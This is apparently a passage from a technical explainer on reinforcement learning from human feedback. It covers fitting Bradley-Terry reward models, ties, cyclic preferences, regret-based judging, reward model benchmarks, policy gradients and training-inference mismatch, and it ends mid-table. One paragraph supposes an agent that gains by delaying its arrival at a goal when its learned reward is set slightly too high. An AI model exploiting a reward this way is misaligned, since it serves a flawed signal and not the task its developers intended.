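Judges may also disagree because they want different things. If half of them always choose a cautious answer and the other half always choose a bold one, the pooled labels look just like those of people with no preference. Collecting more labels won't help developers tell the two cases apart unless they record who gave each label. Some methods choose the judge as well as the question. Zhao and Jun mention one from 2024 that takes each judge's expertise into account.

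Fatigue is a plausible source of error, but the evidence for it here is weak. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people make more mistakes after long periods of judging, but do not measure this. They trained a statistical model on the early answers to predict some of the later ones, which reduced the number of answers needed by up to 30%. They also let judges rate how strongly they prefer a clip, from 0 to 1. However, the program that stood in for the judge based this rating on how good the winning clip was, not on how much better it was than the other, so a comparison between two excellent clips with almost the same reward could count as a very strong preference.

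Some comparisons are too hard for the judge. A "can't tell" button helps if the judge notices the problem, but not if the judge is confidently wrong, as with OpenAI's robot that only appeared to be grasping. Medical answers may need an expert, which makes every label more expensive.

The cheaper option is to let another model judge. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won the comparison. Melikidze and colleagues say they don't mean to replace human judgment entirely.

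Training on a weak AI judge's labels can harm a policy's general ability even when its win rate is high. Oh and colleagues tried several judges, including a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small and older language model. Policies trained on its labels often won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting point, but some lost more than 10 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The win rate did not reveal this loss because the same judge had supplied the labels and decided the wins. With Skywork, a much stronger reward model, win rates were only 50% to 60%, and the trade-off with general ability was milder. A team that relies on an AI judge should therefore also test its policy on something the judge does not score.

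## Fitting the reward model

A judge's answer records which of two items the judge preferred, but not by how much. Fitting a numerical reward to such answers therefore requires an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. Most researchers use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From rewards to choices

In the Bradley-Terry model, every item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

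$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item with three times its rival's strength wins three times out of four. A neural network can put out negative numbers, so the usual method sets $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the reward $r_i$ can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ equals 0.5 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 or 0 as they move apart. Its value depends only on the difference between the rewards. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way.

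For robots and games, the items are segments, and each segment's score is the sum of the rewards that the network $\hat r$ gives to its steps:

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t \hat r(o_t^B, a_t^B)\right)$$

For language models, the items are two responses to the same prompt $x$, and the network gives each a single score. The probability that the judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(\hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-))$.

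Training looks for the parameters that make the judges' actual choices most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \left[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, or 0.5 for each in a tie. When there is a clear winner, a pair of responses contributes $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-))$ to the loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

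### One comparison, worked through

Suppose the summed rewards of two clips are 1.2 and 0.2, and the judge prefers the first. The difference is 1, so the model gave this choice a probability of 0.731, and the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference is $0.731 - 1 = -0.269$. Gradient descent therefore widens the difference by raising the rewards in the winning clip and lowering those in the losing one. The gradient has the same magnitude for the reward at every step, because the label doesn't show which step mattered, and the network can learn this only from many different pairs.

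Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. The probability then becomes $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708$. This small change has a large effect on surprising labels:

| Winner's reward minus loser's | Probability | Loss | Size of gradient | Size of gradient with 10% random answers |
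|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 | 0.606 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 | 0.439 |

Without the correction for labelling errors, a label has more effect on the reward model the more it contradicts the model's prediction. The correction makes this effect shrink again when the contradiction is extreme, because the judge probably made a mistake.

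### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the total of a 25-step segment by $25c$. The total of any other 25-step segment rises by the same amount, so the predicted preference between the two stays the same. If all episodes have the same length, the constant doesn't change which policy is best either.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when an attempt can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If every reward goes up by 2, the agent earns 1 point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal for ever. Both sets of rewards fit comparisons between segments of equal length equally well. Knox and colleagues suspect this is one reason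 researchers so often give their tasks a fixed length.

With language models, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

Researchers use different conventions to normalise the learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled them to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) requires the rewards of all possible actions in a situation to add up to zero.

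The scale of the reward comes from the judges' inconsistency. If they choose $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time, the fitted reward difference between $A$ and $B$ is about 1, and if they do so 95% of the time, it is about 3. If the judges are perfectly consistent, the fit keeps improving as the differences grow, so the data don't determine a scale. Knox and colleagues show that this loses information an agent needs when choosing between risky options. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. A perfectly consistent judge ranks the prize first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10.

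Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank items correctly, so an ordinary binary classifier can replace Bradley-Terry. The preceding example shows a limit of this argument. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but not for a policy that maximises an average over uncertain outcomes, because the average depends on the sizes of the rewards.

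### Building and training the network

The Atari reward model of 2017 computed a reward from the last four observations. For text, developers usually start from a pretrained language model and add one small layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. Much of the reward model's ability comes from the pretrained model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat others built on 70-billion-parameter models on mathematics.

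Much simpler reward models can also work. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored long answers on nine qualities, including completeness, factuality and grammar, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between paired answers' scores. This is in effect a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the nine scores. It predicted human choices about as well as leading language models. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights.

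A large network can memorise a few thousand comparisons without learning what makes one item better. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues set aside about 37% of the comparisons for validation and penalised large parameters, adjusting the penalty to keep the validation loss 10% to 50% above the training loss. Lambert reports that the most common precaution for language models is to go through the data only once. This rule may be too strict. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from many combinations of base model and data, and eight of their eighteen best went through the data twice.

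Some judges also record how strongly they prefer the winner. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference in reward when computing the loss, using larger margins for stronger preferences to train the model to widen the gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank after it scaled up the data.

### Ties and rankings

Ties are too common to ignore. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) analyses 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, and 20.4% of them are ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each side pulls the two scores together, but the model still can't predict how often ties occur. A model that Davidson proposed in 1970 adds the tie as a third outcome. If $d$ is the difference in reward, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are in proportion to

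$$e^{d/2}, \quad e^{-d/2} \quad \text{and} \quad \nu,$$

where a larger $\nu$ means more ties. With $d = 1$ and $\nu = 1$, the better item wins 51% of the time, loses 19% and ties 31%. Leaving out the ties, it wins 73%, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Judges can also rank several items at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. Each response appears in several pairs, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled the pairs into the data as if they were unrelated. OpenAI therefore put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses.

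The Plackett-Luce model handles the ranking as a whole. It assumes that the judge first picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three items,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}}.$$

With two items, the Plackett-Luce ranking model is the Bradley-Terry model. Rankings can also show disagreements among judges that can't be detected from pairwise comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that determining the mix of preferences among judges who want different things requires rankings of at least three responses.

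### When choices do not follow the logistic curve

The logistic function is one possible link function. Thurstone's 1927 model uses the cumulative normal distribution, which has a very similar shape. Luo and colleagues prove learning guarantees for a family of link functions that includes both.

A more serious problem is that one curve may not suit every pair. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Choice theorists have long predicted that people distinguish near-copies more sharply than overall scores imply, because only a few details differ. In votes with a clear winner, Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B 64.7% of the time, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. The log-odds of winning were larger than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, by a factor of 1.37 for two versions of the same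 model and 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation.

A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error in the odds between related models and hardly changed the leaderboard. Reward models might have the same problem, since their training data often pair two responses from one policy. But the Arena analysis scores each model rather than each answer, and Bakshi and colleagues present the extension to reward models only as a hypothesis.

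The Bradley-Terry model can still be fitted when its assumption about preferences is false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, where the pairs that occur most often count most towards closeness. Two teams with the same judges could therefore learn different rewards if they asked about different pairs.

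Pukdee and colleagues also show that the assumption holds automatically if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two sources. A developer can arrange this by drawing winners from a "good" generator and losers from a "bad" one. The learned score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good generator is to produce a response than the bad one, which may have little to do with quality. This may help explain why Melikidze and colleagues found that the reward model improved least when they always treated a large model's answer as better than a small model's.

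Inconsistent judges can distort the reward too. Random slips mostly shrink the differences between rewards, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two datasets was biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They recommend checking whether answers reflect real preferences before combining them. Assuming that 10% of answers are random doesn't correct this kind of error.

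### Preferences that go in circles

Scores on a single scale imply that if $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, then $A$ beats $C$. A judge with a perfectly sensible rule can violate this. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, consider a judge who prefers whichever robot is better on two of three qualities. Suppose three robots rank as follows:

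| Robot | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose a judge compares three robots on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. A beats B on position and speed, B beats C on position and stability, and C beats A on speed and stability. If the judge compares each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three robots the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either robot winning each comparison, even though the judge always gives the same answer for a given pair. Majority voting in a group can also produce such a cycle, even when every member has a consistent ranking.

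*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which can represent cyclic preferences because it scores pairs of responses instead of individual responses. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, so $s(y, y') = -s(y', y)$. For example, if responses A, B and C are equally spaced in that order around a circle, and $s(y, y')$ is the sine of the angle from $y$ to $y'$ in that direction, then A has a positive score against B, B against C, and C against A.

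No item now has the highest reward, so training needs another objective. Colaço Carr and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. With the three robots, that means choosing each a third of the time. They prove that, in finite environments that meet a standard condition, an exact solution takes polynomial time to find, as it does with ordinary rewards.

It is doubtful that real cycles are common enough to justify this. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from the data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, which suggests that most of them were noise. Bakshi and colleagues found that models allowing cycles predicted unseen Arena votes hardly any better than models that did not. However, Colaço Carr and colleagues cite several studies in which training on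 pairwise preferences beat training on a scalar reward in short tasks. The Arena result also concerns whole models, and averaging over thousands of prompts could hide cycles among individual answers. A scalar reward is still the sensible starting point, because there is little evidence that cycles do much harm.

### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

People may also judge a clip by something other than its total reward. Knox and colleagues imagine two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall and will crash just after the clip ends. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

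Their alternative assumes that people judge by regret, the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Where chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would earn from state $s$. The speeding car has high regret because it ends in a terrible position. The probability of preferring a clip is then a logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own.

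Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a grid. They taught people the game's rewards as sums of money and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the person's actual choice, so regret fitted better but left most of the variation unexplained. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often when there were few comparisons, and both models always did when there were many.

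Regret is harder to use because $V^*$ depends on the reward being learned. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ from a set of policies prepared in advance. The regret model also assumes that judges recognise good decisions, which is less likely in a field they don't know well.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge by regret but the developer fits the usual summed-reward model. The network then learns to assign zero to the best action and a negative number to every other action. If it learned this perfectly, no harm would follow, because only a policy that always takes the best action would reach a total of zero. But adding the same constant to every number would fit the comparisons equally well. If every number is slightly too high, an agent in a task that ends at a goal can gain by delaying its arrival.

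*SP3O* (2026) proposes a preference model between summed reward and regret. It accounts for where a clip ends, since people usually prefer to finish nearer the goal even when the total rewards are equal, and it requires less knowledge of the environment than regret does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead explores ways to lead people to choose as the model assumes. The written instructions to the Hopper's judges in 2017 did something similar.

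### Testing the reward model before using it

The simplest test of a reward model is to hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model gives the preferred option the higher score. No model can reach 100% if judges disagree. Suppose each judge independently gives the majority's answer 85% of the time. Two judges then agree on 74.5% of pairs, while a model that always predicts the majority's answer matches a single judge on 85%. A model can therefore match a judge more often than another judge does, but in this example it can't exceed 85%.

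That limit is lower for subjective questions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 81% agreement for purely human labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Labels from language models alone reached 75% and 63%. Agreement rose to 93% and 84% with a process that combined people, language models and a search for examples like those the reward model got wrong.

Public benchmarks let researchers compare reward models on the same data. The first was RewardBench, from 2024. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In most areas, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The ties area uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly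 favouring any of the right ones. In the 2025 results, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters came first with 84.1%, but it scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Lambert's 2026 list of benchmarks also includes tests for agents, images and individual steps of reasoning.

How well a benchmark score predicts the final result depends on how the developer uses the reward model. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, the benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built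 on a different model family from the policy.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also reports only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance, and notes that reward models of similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the relationship had become negative among the top models on the original RewardBench.

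A reward model's accuracy on test pairs can be a poor predictor of the trained policy's performance, for several likely reasons. The test pairs may look nothing like the responses that the policy produces during training. Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores, so a reward model can rank a policy's responses perfectly but score them so similarly that the policy gets little gradient signal. The reward model may also pick the right winner for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. Accuracy alone predicted the trained policy's performance poorly, but on one benchmark a score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with that performance.

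For policy-gradient training, Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of the reward model at the top of a leaderboard rather than simply downloading the model. They advise developers to apply the recipe in their own set-up, starting from a model of the same family as the policy.

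## What a policy needs before gradients can train it

Policy-gradient methods train a policy to earn more of the learned reward by differentiating the probabilities of its actions instead of the reward. Backpropagation alone can't train the policy because the random draw that picks each action has no derivative, and the game or simulator usually has none that a computer can calculate.

### Deriving the policy gradient

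The expected return is an average over all possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, in this case the total of its learned rewards. Changing $\theta$ makes some trajectories more probable and others less, but a given trajectory keeps the same return. The derivative therefore applies only to the probabilities:

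$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

Nobody can list every trajectory, and this sum is not yet an average that sampling could estimate. The chain rule solves the problem. Since $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \nabla_\theta p_\theta / p_\theta$, it follows that $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, and so

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, \Big[ R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \Big].$$

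This is the average of the product in brackets over trajectories that the policy produces, so running the policy several times gives an estimate.

The probability of a trajectory is a product. The environment supplies the first observation, the policy picks an action, the environment supplies the next observation, and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in the sum contain $\theta$. As Lambert shows in his derivation, the derivatives of all the environment's terms are zero. What remains is

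$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. The gradient of its logarithm, known as the score, is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The update multiplies this direction by a number for how well things turned out. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds a refinement: an action can't affect rewards that came before it, so the algorithm can multiply each score by the later rewards only.

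The formula requires the policy to draw its actions from a probability distribution. The training program must be able to compute the log-probability of the action drawn, and this log-probability must have a useful derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The trajectories must come from the same policy that the program differentiates.

The environment and the human judge do not have to be differentiable. The reward model usually is, but policy gradients use only its output, not its gradient, so any other source of numerical rewards would work. Policy gradients can also train a language model, even though tokens are discrete, because the probability of each token changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

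### A policy with one parameter

Suppose a policy has two actions and takes action 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, the logistic function used earlier for preferences. The learned reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so the expected reward is $\sigma(\theta)$. Its slope is $\sigma(\theta)(1 - \sigma(\theta))$, which is 0.25 at $\theta = 0$.

The training program can't see this formula in a real task. It draws one action and multiplies the reward by the score, which is $1 - \sigma(\theta)$ for action 1 and $-\sigma(\theta)$ for action 2:

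| Action drawn | Probability | Reward | Score | Estimate of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The two estimates average to the true gradient, 0.25, though neither equals it. A single draw has a standard deviation of 0.25, as large as the gradient, and averaging 100 draws reduces this to 0.025.

Adding 10 to both rewards changes the estimates to 5.5 and −5. They still average 0.25, but their standard deviation is now 5.25, so the same precision takes 441 times as many draws. Subtracting 0.5 from the original rewards instead makes both estimates 0.25, so one draw is enough. The average doesn't change because the scores of all the actions, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero. This is convenient for learned rewards, because comparisons determine them only up to a constant for each prompt. That constant affects how noisy the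 gradient estimates are but not their average direction. In practice, algorithms subtract an estimate of the average reward, called a baseline.

A different policy takes action 1 whenever $\theta$ is above 0, and action 2 otherwise. Its expected reward is 0 up to the threshold and 1 beyond it, so the slope is zero on both sides and undefined at the threshold. At $\theta = -0.1$, a small increase would take the policy from the worst possible result to the best, but the gradient is zero, so gradient ascent does not change $\theta$. More samples don't help, because the policy takes action 2 every time. Evolution strategies can train this policy, as a later section explains.

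A language model that always outputs its most probable token behaves like the threshold policy, so developers sample tokens at random during training, even if they later turn the randomness off.

### Differentiating through a learned value function

Some robot controllers are deterministic, with a network that maps each observation to an exact torque for each joint. Such a policy has no log-probability to differentiate, but its actions change smoothly with its parameters, and a second way to compute the gradient uses this smoothness.

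The algorithm trains another network, $Q(o, a)$, to predict the return after taking action $a$ in situation $o$. This value network is differentiable, so the chain rule can run from the predicted return to the action and from the action to the policy's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(o)\, \nabla_a Q(o, a)\Big|_{a = \mu_\theta(o)}\right]$$

where $\mu_\theta(o)$ is the action that the policy chooses. This is the deterministic policy gradient. Suppose the torque is simply $\theta$, its current value is 0.5, and the predicted return is $-(a - 2)^2$. The slope at 0.5 is 3, so the torque should rise. The algorithm learns this without trying any other torque. For a robot with twenty joints, one calculation gives a direction for every joint, whereas the score-function method gets a single number from each attempt.

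The weakness is that the policy's updates depend on the slope of a learned function. If the true best torque is 2 but the value network peaks at 3, the policy will settle at 3. Murphy describes an algorithm, TD3, that takes several precautions. It trains two value networks and uses the lower prediction, because a single network tends to overestimate. It also adds noise to the actions and updates the policy only after the value networks have had time to stabilise. With preference-based rewards, the value network must also adjust as the reward model changes, which is why PEBBLE rescores its stored experience.

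Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind PB², does the same with random actions. It writes each action as a smooth function of the parameters and separate noise, for example $a = \mu_\theta(o) + s_\theta(o)\,\epsilon$, where $s_\theta$ sets how far the actions spread. With the noise $\epsilon$ held fixed, the action has a slope in $\theta$. The algorithm also needs log-probabilities, because it adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. Not every distribution can be rewritten this way, and Murphy gives mixtures of normal distributions as an exception. Murphy also describes a 2025 method, Wasserstein policy optimisation, that uses the value network's slope without this rewriting, although its practical version assumes a single normal distribution.

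| | Score-function route | Value-function route |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Discrete or continuous | Continuous, in the standard form |
| What must be smooth | The log-probability of each action | The action itself, and the value network |
| Extra network | Optional | Required |
| Experience | From the current policy, or reweighted | Can be old |
| Main weakness | Noisy estimates | Errors in the value network's slope |

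### Policies that fail, and ways round the problem

Many useful policies fit neither column:

| Policy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A program of if-then rules | Changing a constant slightly usually changes nothing, and an instruction can't change slightly |
| A hard decision tree | Moving a threshold slightly usually sends every case down the same branch |
| An integer-only network | Weights can't move by a fraction, and rounding has a slope of zero |
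| A text prompt | There is no small step from one word to another |
| Several separately built parts | Derivatives can't pass from one part to the next |

Policy gradients need a gradient only for the parts of a system that training has to change. If an assistant consists of a language model, a search engine and a calculator, and only the language model needs training, the other two can count as part of the environment and policy gradients work as usual.

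A policy can also be smooth and still be hard to train. Diffusion policies produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in many small steps. Murphy notes that the probability of the final action is difficult to compute, which rules out ordinary PPO. One solution treats each refining step as a separate action, which makes trajectories much longer. Another fixes the noise in advance and backpropagates through all the steps.

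The most direct remedy for hard choices is to relax them. The threshold policy becomes trainable if it takes action 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta / T)$, where a smaller $T$ makes the choice sharper. With $T = 1$, the slope at $\theta = -1$ is about 0.2. With $T = 0.1$, the policy is much closer to the original, but the slope there is only about 0.0005, so learning almost stops. Designers often start with a large $T$ and reduce it during training. A decision tree can be relaxed by sending each case down both branches with different weights, but a tree ten levels deep then has to evaluate 1,023 splits for each decision instead of ten. The policy's behaviour can also change when the designer makes the choices hard again.

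Straight-through estimates keep the hard operation but skip it when computing the gradient. An integer network rounds a weight of 0.3 to 0 in the forward run, and backpropagation then treats the weight as if it had not been rounded. Small updates accumulate in the unrounded weight until it crosses 0.5 and the rounded weight becomes 1. This often works, but the result is not the true gradient of the network in use, so following it is not generally guaranteed to improve the policy. Training also requires storing the unrounded weights throughout, which uses much of the memory that integers were meant to save.

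Another option is to train an ordinary neural network first and then fit the tree, program or integer network to imitate it. This requires a second round of training, and a simple tree may be unable to reproduce what the network does. Small mistakes can also lead the copy into situations the original never reached, where the copy has no example to follow. Since people judged the original's behaviour, someone should check the copy's behaviour separately.

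If the developer has access to the language model's internals, they can replace the words of a prompt with vectors of continuous numbers. Gradients can adjust these vectors, but people can no longer read the prompt. Otherwise, a second language model can write the prompts. Policy gradients can train this second model because the prompt is its action, but each prompt has to be tested on enough examples to produce a meaningful reward.

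### When training and generation use different probabilities

In principle, a large language model appears to meet all the conditions, because it samples tokens from known, smooth probabilities. But developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs load the same parameters but don't always compute exactly the same probability for a given token.

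Rounding is one reason a policy's token probabilities can differ between generation and training. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a four-bit number format: (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Generation produces tokens one at a time while training processes them in parallel, so the two often add numbers in different orders. The generating program may also use less precise numbers, or parameters that are several updates old.

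The derivation above fails if the text is sampled from a distribution other than the policy's. In the two-action example, suppose the training program gives action 1 a probability of 0.5, but the generating program gives it 0.6. If both actions earn a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn and the average update should be zero. Instead, it is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so $\theta$ rises. The generating program then receives the new $\theta$ and, if its error persists, again gives action 1 a slightly higher probability than the training program does. Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift.

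Drift grows with the average reward. If both actions earned 10, the average update would be 1. A learned reward includes an arbitrary constant, which doesn't affect the average update when the probabilities match but changes the drift when they don't. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt removes the drift in this small example but only reduces it in long responses, where some half-finished answers are already more promising than others.

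#### How much damage it does

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with VeXact, a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with REINFORCE, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used generating program. The run with vLLM improved at first but deteriorated after step 280:

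| Generating program | Training reward | Reward on a held-out maths competition |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The average disagreement between vLLM and the training program was small, but in a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the two sometimes differed on a single token by a factor of about 2.7. This model also deteriorated with vLLM under GRPO, the policy-gradient method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Its training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell to about 0.4 in one version of the algorithm and close to zero in another. Runs with other random seeds led to the same conclusion.

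In the version that fell close to zero, the estimated distance between the old and new policies, a common warning signal, stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The signal failed because the training program had computed both sets of probabilities. Comparing the probabilities that the training and inference programs give to the same tokens is a more direct check. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the gap between these probabilities consistently grew before a run collapsed.

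Mild mismatch doesn't always make training unstable. Marek and Ryabinin trained a model of the same size for 800 steps with an eight-bit generating program and no correction, and training remained stable. They think drift needs time to accumulate. Response length may also explain the difference, since they used short responses and the VeXact experiment allowed responses of more than 20,000 tokens.

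All these experiments rewarded mathematics answers that a program could check. The bias doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it should also affect training with rewards learned from people. But developers more often use a KL penalty with learned rewards, and the penalty may limit the drift. The experiments don't show how large the damage would be in that setting.

#### Removing the mismatch or correcting for it

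Matching the two programs exactly removes the cause, but fixing the order of calculation slows generation. Qi and colleagues propose a simpler solution, which is to switch the number format from BF16, the usual choice, to FP16. Both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range with larger gaps between numbers. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16.

One test compared BF16 and FP16 on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. With BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. With FP16, training reached about 99%. The format made little difference to the model's scores before training, so the improvement probably came from better gradients. FP16 has a narrower range, however, so very small gradients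 can round to zero unless the software scales them up, and very large models may produce numbers too big for the format.

FP16 helps less with some mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The choice of experts is all-or-nothing, like the threshold policy's choice, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token through different ones. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three such models in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. One, Qwen1.5-MoE, averaged 31.0% on five sets of mathematics problems with FP16, the same as with no correction. Qi and colleagues saw a benefit on a mixture-of-experts model, but they combined FP16 with other corrections.

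The usual correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each update by the training program's probability for the token divided by the generating program's. In the two-action example, the weights are 0.5/0.6 for action 1 and 0.5/0.4 for action 2, and the average update returns to zero. If the two programs disagree sharply on a rare token, its weight can be so large that it dominates the batch's update. Developers therefore cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias.

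The choice of cap matters a great deal. For Qwen1.5-MoE, Yu and colleagues report these average accuracies:

| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% |
| No correction | 31.0% |
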